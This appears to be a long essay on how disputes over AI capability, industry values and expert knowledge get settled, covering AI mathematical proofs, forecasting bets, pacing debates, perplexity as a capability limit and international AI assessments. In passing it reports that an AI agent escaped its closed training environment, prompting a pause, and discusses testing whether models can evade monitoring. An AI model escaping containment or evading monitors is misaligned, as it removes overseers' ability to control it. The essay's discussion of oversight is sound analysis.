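The Lean proofs ended any serious argument about whether AI could solve hard, open problems in mathematics. Sceptics could not blame a badly marked benchmark, and the model could not have memorised the answer, because nobody knew it. Fortnow had not checked the refutation himself, but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was "toast". Within days, other researchers had posted simpler proofs.

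A valid proof may not prove the theorem it is claimed to prove. Another of OpenAI's October results was a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports the findings of outside experts whom OpenAI asked to examine the proof. A computer could confirm that the proof was valid, but people had to judge whether it proved what OpenAI had announced. OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The experts wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

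The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. Lean cannot detect this, because a proof is equally valid whoever had the ideas. Someone who knows the field has to read the older papers and judge how much the new proof draws on them.

A person can check a proof without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours in his first term as a graduate student working through every step of a difficult proof. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he writes, "I had nothing." He understood it only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof. Something similar is happening with the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes a simpler refutation that appeared a month after the first. OpenAI calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research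 data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

Experts can also agree that a theorem is true but disagree about how much it matters, as with the new 3-SAT algorithm. With *a* set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, a problem with 65,536 variables gives log *n* = 16 and log log *n* = 4, so the fraction is 4/4 and the bound is 2ⁿ, no better than trying every choice. The fraction falls to a half only when the problem has 2²⁵⁶ variables, a 78-digit number. So Fortnow expects that the algorithm will never beat the programs people already use. It also doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Many theorems relied on the hypothesis to show that other problems are hard. Those theorems have lost that support, but the problems may still be hard.

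In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the 6 October results, but he thinks people who dwell on this misunderstand how mathematics eventually helps the rest of science. He also reports that the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, partly because "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." The group could accept every proof and still raise this objection, since it concerns who should decide what mathematicians work on.

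### Why Patel changed his mind

Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI's success in mathematics carries over to AI research. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

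One of his two main reasons is evidence from inside the companies, including METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled. Over the summer, the heaviest AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to more than $7,000. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. The OpenAI figure is weaker evidence than METR's finding because it measures how much researchers use AI, not how much AI helps them.

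Patel's other reason is the speed of progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved the prize problem without those abilities, and that AI companies need them less than mathematicians do. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while a company mainly wants to know whether a new training method works, so it could benefit greatly from trying thousands of ideas and keeping the ones that succeed.

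AI can be excellent at mathematics and still improve AI more slowly than Patel expects. A computer can check a proof with little computation, but testing an idea about training may require a large and expensive experiment, and a method that works on a small model may not work on a big one. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel also keeps part of his earlier scepticism, arguing that models lack basic learning abilities, that this makes them less productive, and that it is "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work.

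Patel changed his mind without losing a bet. He had spent three months debating the question while new results came in, whereas the tournament's participants had argued mostly about events decades away.

### Two teams that could not find a bet

At a two-day workshop in July 2025, members of the teams behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* looked for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. In November, they published their points of agreement in Asterisk (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*).

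Both camps thought that AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that it might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. Neither outcome would do much to show who was right. They also agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, which they defined as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans. Narayanan and Kapoor clearly conceded that their view would have failed or stopped being useful if somebody built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, though this could take ten years to test.

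Evidence that arrives sooner could also change Narayanan and Kapoor's minds. They have acknowledged that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself repeatedly. According to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum (*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*), Narayanan also said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. The two camps disagree about how far benchmark scores overstate AI's usefulness in real work, and have planned to develop measures that would distinguish between the futures they predict.

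The verdict on a forecast can depend on which measure people choose. The *AI 2027* team graded progress in 2025 at 65% of their scenario's pace, but the newsletter Second Thoughts argued that the most important part of the forecast was how much AI speeds up AI research, and that this was at only 17% of the predicted level. Someone choosing between these figures afterwards could call the scenario either nearly right or badly wrong.

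The joint statement also predicts that AI will not be able to "independently discover new science" by early 2029. The October proofs, which came less than a year after the statement, refute this prediction if mathematics counts as science and a model works independently when people give it the problem. The statement leaves both points open, so the people who made the prediction could agree about everything the model did and still disagree about whether they had been wrong.

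### When a dispute is likely to end

These cases suggest four conditions that help end a dispute about capability. The first is that the claim is precise. "Gold at the Olympiad" was precise enough for Christiano to concede, while "independently discover new science" was not.

Both sides also have to accept the judge. A proof checker is close to an ideal judge, at least once experts have confirmed that it is checking the right theorem. The judge can also be a person. For one tournament question, forecasters estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put it at 1% and experts at 9%. Bostrom's answer will resolve the question, but it will change minds only among people who trust his judgment about AGI.

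A forecast can help settle a dispute only if the wait for the result is fairly short. Christiano and Yudkowsky waited less than four years, and even then a reader had forgotten what was at stake. Many of the people arguing about a forecast for 2100 will die before anyone can check it.

Finally, the parties need to set the terms before they know the result. Impagliazzo and Paturi stated their hypothesis 27 years before an AI refuted it, so nobody could adjust it to suit the outcome. In the Yang–Mills case, OpenAI proposed the formal test of its own claim, and the committee had to strengthen the test.

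A claim can meet all four conditions and still matter little to the larger dispute, as the Olympiad bet did. Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about something much more important in the debate that Patel published. Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil gave 20%. If we take Kokotajlo's figure as 50%, he thought this outcome 2.5 times as likely as Erdil did, and Erdil thought its absence 1.6 times as likely as Kokotajlo did. Either result would be some evidence about whose forecast was better, and they will have it within about two years. But they would still need to agree on who decides whether an AI is better than any human expert.

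Erdil also made predictions for 2027 that are easier to check. He predicted that AI would be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, so he presumably expects these things too. If they happen, that will be evidence against people who expected less, but it won't show whether Erdil or Kokotajlo is right.

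### Moving the goalposts or fixing the test?

Tests of AI can be faulty, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified, and faulty tests should be changed. But people often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts, which means changing what counts as success because AI has succeeded. One way to tell a fair correction from moving the goalposts is to ask whether the fault would be just as serious if the result had gone the other way. The Yang–Mills committee could explain why OpenAI's first theorem was too weak without referring to who had proved it. The committee also said exactly what a stronger theorem would need to show, and accepted the result when the proof passed.

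An objection to a test result is more credible if it was raised before the result came in. Before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* distinguished results that would generate hype from results that would tell us something new. A specialised Google system had already solved four of the six problems in 2024. After AI systems achieved gold-medal scores in 2025, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five problems they solved were no harder than ones AI could already do. That argument might have looked like an excuse if Epoch had not explained beforehand why a medal might not mean much.

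Christiano's 4% forecast had a similar problem. Readers pointed out in 2022 that the contest problem hardest for people might be easy for a machine. Christiano agreed that his definition was imperfect but kept it. He said people could count it against him if an AI solved such a problem, even though he would consider that a technicality.

Someone can also accept that AI has passed a test and then propose a harder one. Suppose a mathematician once said that AI would never prove an important theorem, and now says that real mathematics means asking good questions. They have moved the goalposts if they pretend they always held this view. If they admit they were wrong about proofs, the new claim is worth considering, though they should say what kind of question would count as good. Fortnow has made that admission, and still believes that AI will not, on its own, find the techniques needed to settle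 P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. An AI proof could show that he is wrong, if people agree on what "on its own" means. But because he gave no date, the lack of such a proof can never show that he is right.

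## Are value disagreements inside the AI industry easier to settle?

In late 2026, leaders and staff at AI companies disagree about how fast to build AI, whether people should ever hand decisions to it, whether to publish the weights of their models, and which military uses to allow. No tool can settle these questions the way a proof checker can settle an argument about a theorem, but companies decide them anyway, sometimes within days.

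### How fast to go

Amodei wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In the second of his essays on pace, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. The last reason is a belief about facts, and he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

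In *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence. America's lead over China is much shorter than the time needed. So Lifland's team at the AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the team would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

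Lifland's team also wants to avoid losing to China, and much of its disagreement with Amodei is about how long alignment will take. Others in the industry object to any outside limits. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes technology leaders who bristled at the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own.

### Whether to hand decisions to AI

Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. This view combines a forecast about what will happen with a value judgment about what should. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that the expectation is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, but added, "People don't always think it's good."

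Supporters of a handover argue that people should drive far less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Suppose that an AI deciding which emergency patients to treat first makes 2 mistakes in every 100 cases, and doctors make 5. Someone who cares only about the patients' health will let the AI decide, but someone who also wants a person to answer for the decision may prefer the doctors despite the three extra mistakes. A larger gap might change the second person's mind, but the two would still value human control differently.

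Amodei told the New York Times in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He has also said that people will want to stay in charge of many decisions even if they decide less well. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

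Amodei replied on the day Mills's report appeared. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and insisted that AI remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposes letting AI govern, but often favours letting it do a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). But Amodei did not address his own earlier remarks (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*).

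Amodei, Wang and Altman all say that people should govern, so they may disagree less than the exchange suggests. But it's hard to say where a task ends and governing begins. In a 2024 essay, Amodei imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Distributing resources this way looks much more like governing than driving a car does.

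OpenAI's leaders take the firmer position that good behavior is not enough. They wrote on 30 November that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding (Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Two people could agree on every fact about a benevolent AI that nobody could overrule and still disagree about whether they would be content to live under it.

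### Weights and weapons

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run and alter the model, and the developer can't undo the release. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued in his letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that open models would stop a few companies from holding all the power. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Anthropic keeps its weights secret, and one of its main reasons for delaying training was to protect them better.

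Much of this dispute is about facts, such as how easily people can remove a published model's safeguards and whether attackers or defenders gain more from access to the model. But two people who agreed on these facts might still disagree about whether concentrated power is worse than wider misuse.

The military dispute also mixes disagreement about what AI can do with disagreement over values. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei objected to the weapons largely because current AI was too unreliable, an objection that better AI could remove. He objected to the surveillance as incompatible with democratic values, so a more accurate model would not change his answer. That month, according to Mills, he told CBS that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be "needed for the defense of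 democracy" if adversaries deployed them first.

### How the arguments end

Often someone in charge settles a value disagreement by making a decision. The training delay set by Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, runs from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei considers this a small first step towards a speed limit. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment.

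Staff can still disagree with such an order, and Amodei can't give one to OpenAI. OpenAI says its own pause came "at a real competitive cost", and it wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

A company can also write down its choices so that staff don't have to argue about each case. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company's models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, organises the spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets.

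A list of values doesn't settle what to do when those values conflict. Suppose a user asks for help with a legal but very dangerous mountain climb. Respect for human agency is a reason to help, and minimizing harm is a reason to hold back. Two OpenAI employees could both endorse the Spec and still want different answers. OpenAI accepts that its models will need judgment in cases its instructions don't cover, so some of the disagreement shifts to how it should train that judgment.

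The company that wrote the rules can also change them. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. In February 2025 it removed that promise. The principles had settled the dispute for almost seven years, but evidently not everyone at Google had come to share the protesters' view.

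People can reach a compromise by leaving the hardest part open. Altman and Brockman propose that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and that these limits loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they say that keeping people in control is both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to limit it. Someone who hopes to stop at the first limit and someone who expects to pass it within a year could both agree to this. But the signatories would have to argue later about where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, and what would happen if one didn't. The proposal doesn't specify any of these, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

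A law binds people who voted against it and applies to every company in its territory. Amodei wants American legislation to require risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and some way to pace frontier AI development. He wants federal law to be mainly a floor, so states could go further in most areas. He also argues that obeying federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points.

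Such a law would still leave courts to decide what counts as reasonable care when a model causes harm. It would not bind Chinese developers, so Lifland's main objection would remain. But it would partly address Karpf's complaint about letting Amodei set the pace, since elected legislators would set it instead.

People who lose an argument inside a company can leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called this *exit*, in contrast to *voice*, which means staying and complaining. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021 after disagreements about how to develop AI safely. Their departure ended OpenAI's internal argument with them but created a competitor. The two companies now disagree in public, and each has to consider how far it might fall behind the other if it slows down.

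Amodei thinks competition can also spread good practices. When people accept a job at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices persuaded them. He says those companies become much more interested in a practice after a few people have cited it. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages its rivals to race, and that even its best safety practices are "woefully inadequate".

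When dissenters leave a company, people can appear to agree more than they do. Suppose a company has 100 cautious employees and 100 impatient ones, and the cautious ones leave to found a rival. Each company is now unanimous, although nobody has changed their mind.

### Are factual disputes harder?

There is a good case that value disagreements are easier to settle, because people can compromise on them. If one executive wants to release a model today and another wants to wait four weeks, they can agree to wait two. But if they disagree about whether the model can evade its monitors, there is no halfway answer to agree on. They could plan on a 50% chance that it can, but this would describe neither executive's belief and wouldn't change what the model can do.

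Authority has the same limitation. When Amodei orders a six-week delay, training starts at least six weeks later, but if he announced that the monitoring worked, that would not improve it.

But companies also act despite unanswered factual questions. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against misuse for biological and other weapons, although it had not determined that the model was dangerous enough to require them. Staff could follow the same procedures whether or not they thought the model was harmless.

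The claim that factual disputes are harder to settle often rests on an uneven comparison, in which people consider a value dispute resolved once they act but a factual dispute resolved only once they agree. If agreement is the test for both, factual disputes are often easier to settle. Physicists argued for years about whether Joseph Weber had detected gravitational waves, but after the LIGO detectors picked them up in 2015, hardly anyone doubted that they exist. The Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria attacked the death penalty in 1764, and people are still arguing about it. They have better evidence about deterrence than Beccaria had, but many of them care more about whether the state may kill or whether a murderer deserves to die.

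Stevenson expected that when people shared beliefs but still disagreed in attitude, settling the disagreement would take persuasion. Koçak and colleagues likewise expect disputes over values to need persuasion or negotiation. These methods can work, but they can take much longer than AI companies have to choose a release date. Hardly anyone now defends slavery, which respectable people defended openly two centuries ago, but that change took generations and, in the United States, a war.

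Factual disputes don't always end sooner. Agreement on a forecast for 2100 may be as hard to reach as agreement on the death penalty.

Value disputes seem somewhat easier to settle if the test is whether people can act together, because a wrong settlement of a factual dispute can fail even when everybody honours it. If a company settles an argument about monitoring by agreeing on two checks a day, but the model can do serious damage in an hour, the agreement won't protect anybody. A settlement about values usually fails only when people stop accepting it, as Google did with its promise on weapons.

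This advantage is smaller than it looks, because settling a disagreement over values often depends on facts. Amodei's promise to stop if he no longer believed that people could build AI safely states his priorities clearly. But to keep it, Anthropic would have to judge whether safe AI is possible, and he and Lifland disagree about that.

### A limit and its yardstick

OpenAI's proposal ran into this problem within a week. Companies need to measure AI's capability in order to limit it, and OpenAI suggested *perplexity*, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for it on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He thinks most of what AI can do comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently compress, a huge amount of text, and that companies should therefore track how well their models predict.

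Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A tester takes text that was not in the training data and records the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Over *N* tokens,

loss = −(1/*N*) × (log₂ *p*₁ + log₂ *p*₂ + … + log₂ *p*ₙ), and perplexity = 2^loss.

If the model gave four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the logarithms are −1, −2, −2 and −3. The loss is 8/4, or 2, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equal to that of a choice between four equally likely tokens. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions, so a limit on capability would forbid models whose loss falls below some value.

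On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss curve and listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The main one is that loss measures only pre-training and not reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward a model for solving problems, writing code and behaving well.

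Kaplan used OpenAI's models to show how much this matters. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

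A rule against models with losses below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model, while a rule against models with scores above 140 would have stopped o1 and o3 but allowed GPT-4.5. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. He also fears that a limit on pre-training would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, adds that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to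 some recent incidents.

Comparing companies is difficult too, because each measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving it a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. One splits the passage into 250 tokens, so its loss is 2 bits per token and its perplexity is 4. The other splits it into 200 longer tokens, so its loss is 2.5 bits per token and its perplexity is about 5.7. The second model would look worse only because it splits the text into fewer tokens.

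Ivanov concludes in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of AI progress, though he cautions that this may not hold for the leading companies' models. Among open-weight reasoning models of equal perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. Companies that could no longer improve pre-training would probably also put more effort into other ways of improving their models, which could reduce the slowdown.

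OpenAI's own graph supports Kaplan's objection for the past but weakens it for the present. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads it as showing that pre-training improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then hugely by GPT-6.2. A limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025, but a limit set today might restrict the company much more. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph comes from how OpenAI measured the loss, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of test text.

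Perplexity is also a poor measure of how capable a model is relative to people, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even fairly small models of the time beat people at guessing the next token, though they were far worse than people at most work. Yudkowsky commented on OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Companies could therefore agree on a perplexity limit without knowing what a model at that limit could do.

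The factual part of the exchange moved quickly. Within two weeks both companies had published figures they had kept secret, and Kaplan had used OpenAI's own models to show that models with similar losses can have very different abilities. The two sides' positions were also close from the start, since Pachocki had proposed using loss together with other measurements. Kaplan would add a score for the finished model's overall ability, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last is also hard to measure, as METR's widely varying estimates for Anthropic showed.

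The choice of measure also depends on what each company most wants to prevent. Altman and Brockman want to keep AI from getting too far ahead of people, so they need a measure of general intelligence. Kaplan most wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, and the speed of research matters more for that. Better data could show which measure predicts which danger, but the companies would still have to choose how much of each danger to accept, and whether to risk stopping a harmless model or letting a dangerous one through. OpenAI says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and neither company's loss curve can determine that limit.

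## How can policymakers find out what experts know and where they differ?

A minister who hears Pachocki recommend perplexity and Kaplan list its drawbacks probably can't tell who has the better case. The minister could study the question, but *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls this "extremely unpromising", because training gives experts such a large advantage. The alternative is to judge the experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes five kinds of evidence laypeople can use: the experts' arguments, their track records, their interests and biases, how many other experts agree with them, and what other experts think of their competence.

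### Goldman's evidence applied to AI

Laypeople can't check most of the premises in a technical argument, but they may notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as some evidence that the first expert knows more, though he warns that a practised debater can look better informed than a real expert. Some arguments about AI are easy to follow, such as Kaplan's point that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but very different capability scores. It is much harder to judge whether a shortage of computing power will slow AI research, and an official who watches a debate about it may choose a side only because its speaker debates better.

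Credentials can help policymakers exclude people who don't know the field, but they don't help them choose between experts who disagree. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks. Bengio and Hinton warn that people could lose control of AI, but LeCun thinks such warnings are overstated.

The number of experts who share a view is evidence for it only if they reached it at least partly independently. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Even if the guru is usually right, the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

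To see why, suppose expert X would endorse a claim 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. X's endorsement doubles the odds that the claim is true. When a second expert, Y, endorses it too, the odds change by

[P(X endorses | true) / P(X endorses | false)] × [P(Y endorses | X does, true) / P(Y endorses | X does, false)].

If Y is as accurate as X and judges independently, the second ratio is also 2, and the odds rise fourfold. Someone who started at 50% should now be at 80%. If Y just repeats X, the second ratio is 1, and the same person should stay at the 67% that X's word alone justifies. The ratio is also 1 if Y follows X only 60% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether the claim is true or false.

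In November, several forecasters expected faster progress after METR published its estimate of Anthropic's speed-up. An official who counts METR, the AI Futures Project and Dwarkesh Patel as three independent sources for that speed-up is largely counting METR's estimate three times. Goldman allows that a second expert's agreement adds some evidence if that expert looked hard for flaws in the first expert's reasons and found none. But Anthropic's redactions kept the other two from checking much of METR's evidence.

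Experts' interests can also bias their conclusions. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. If a layperson knows that only one of two experts has such an interest, they have a reason to trust the other. In AI, though, experts on every side have something to gain or lose. Goldman adds that a whole field can share a bias, and asking more of its members won't reveal it.

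Track records may be the best evidence, according to Goldman, because laypeople can often check a prediction that they could never have made. For example, only a specialist can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone who is there that day can check. Some AI forecasts are just as easy to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites experts who gave AI an even chance of scoring 55% on a set of hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath by 2027, and 75% by 2030. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) puts the best score five months later at 88%.

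Such records are short and mostly cover benchmarks. The results of the 2022 forecasting tournament suggest that they are little help in deciding whose forecasts for 2100 to trust.

Goldman's layperson, like a juror, has no say in which experts to hear from. Governments can choose both the experts and the questions, and they have done so for AI in two large assessments.

### The International AI Safety Report

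World leaders asked for this report at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the second edition came out in February 2026. Bengio chairs it, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl are the lead writers, and the writing team has more than 30 members. Outside specialists review early drafts. A later draft goes to senior researchers, civil society groups, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and an advisory panel with members chosen by more than 30 governments and international organisations. The contributors disagree about AI. Sayash Kapoor, who sees AI as a normal technology, is one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan is a senior adviser.

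The writers decide which comments to accept, and Bengio is ultimately responsible for the text. A government's nominee can object to a sentence but can't remove it.

Bengio and colleagues usually mark disagreement in ordinary prose, writing that "experts disagree" and then describing the competing views. Their account is most useful to a minister when it also explains the disagreement. For example, some economists expect AI to have little effect on total employment, while others expect wages and employment to fall a lot if AI surpasses people at nearly all tasks. Bengio and colleagues trace this partly to disagreement over whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people and whether new kinds of work will appear. But they don't say how many economists are on each side, so readers can't tell whether the split is even or nine to one.

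They do sometimes give numbers, such as the median forecasts from the survey that asked whether AI progress would triple in speed. They call the survey a pilot study, but do not mention alongside the figures that it had only 18 participants.

Bengio and colleagues use four scenarios for AI's progress up to 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Progress could stall, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960. It could also slow, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate until AI matches or surpasses people at mental work. Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible but give no probabilities. A government can therefore see what to prepare for, but not how to divide its budget, because an outcome with a 2% chance and one with a 50% chance can both be plausible.

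The report recommends no policies. Its stated aim is to bring together the evidence policymakers need. Bengio gave a fuller reason in July, at the United Nations briefing on the other assessment, which he co-chairs. He said facts and preferences are different kinds of things, and that when people mix them, "the truth gets distorted". Recommendations would also turn a scientific panel into a political one.

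A report that recommends no policies still involves value judgments. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition leaves them out to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, partly because other bodies cover the broader effects. That choice is defensible, but it required a judgment about which subjects most needed ministers' attention.

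### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created its own panel in 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Governments were voting on appointments, so the result isn't evidence of how far scientists agree about AI.

The panel's members come from 37 countries and serve in a personal capacity. They include physicists, doctors, economists, a philosopher and the journalist Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the panel with Bengio. They wrote the preliminary report in about six weeks and published it on 1 July. The United Nations (2026) expects their first comprehensive report in 2027.

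Under the panel's rule of "broad consensus", members broadly agree with the findings, but nobody has to endorse every point. *Governing AI for Humanity*, by the UN's AI Advisory Body, has almost the same disclaimer but uses the term "majority consensus". At the briefing, Ressa described the new report as "the minimum we all agree on", which is a stronger claim. Under the written rule, some members may reject a particular sentence, and readers can't tell which sentences are disputed or by how many members.

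The panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus. It does this mostly by giving the range of published forecasts and listing questions it can't yet answer confidently, such as whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies and how much AI helps people who want to make biological weapons. The main text contains no confidence ratings, vote counts or dissenting statements. It also leaves out military AI, including autonomous weapons, because the General Assembly limited the panel to civilian matters.

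By Goldman's reasoning, agreement between the two reports is some evidence that they are right, but weaker evidence than agreement between two groups that had worked separately. Bengio leads both reports, the computer scientists Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf advised on the first and sit on the panel for the second, and the UN panel cites the first report repeatedly.

### Rating evidence and agreement separately

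The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a more exact way to express uncertainty. Its working groups had been using different terms, so its authors met in July 2010 to agree on common ones. The IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* describes the changes.

Under the IPCC's *AR5 Uncertainty Guidance Note*, report authors judge how good the evidence for a finding is and how much experts agree about it. They combine the two judgments into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. Where they can, they also give a probability, using fixed terms such as "likely" for a chance of at least 66%. They have to record how they reached each judgment so that others can check it.

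Confidence in an estimate is different from the probability being estimated. A person can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but have very little confidence in an estimate that AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe.

Evidence and agreement can also come apart, as a rough version of the scale for AI shows.

| | Experts mostly agree | Experts disagree |
|---|---|---|
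| Much evidence | AI can prove hard, open theorems | How far benchmark scores overstate AI's usefulness at work |
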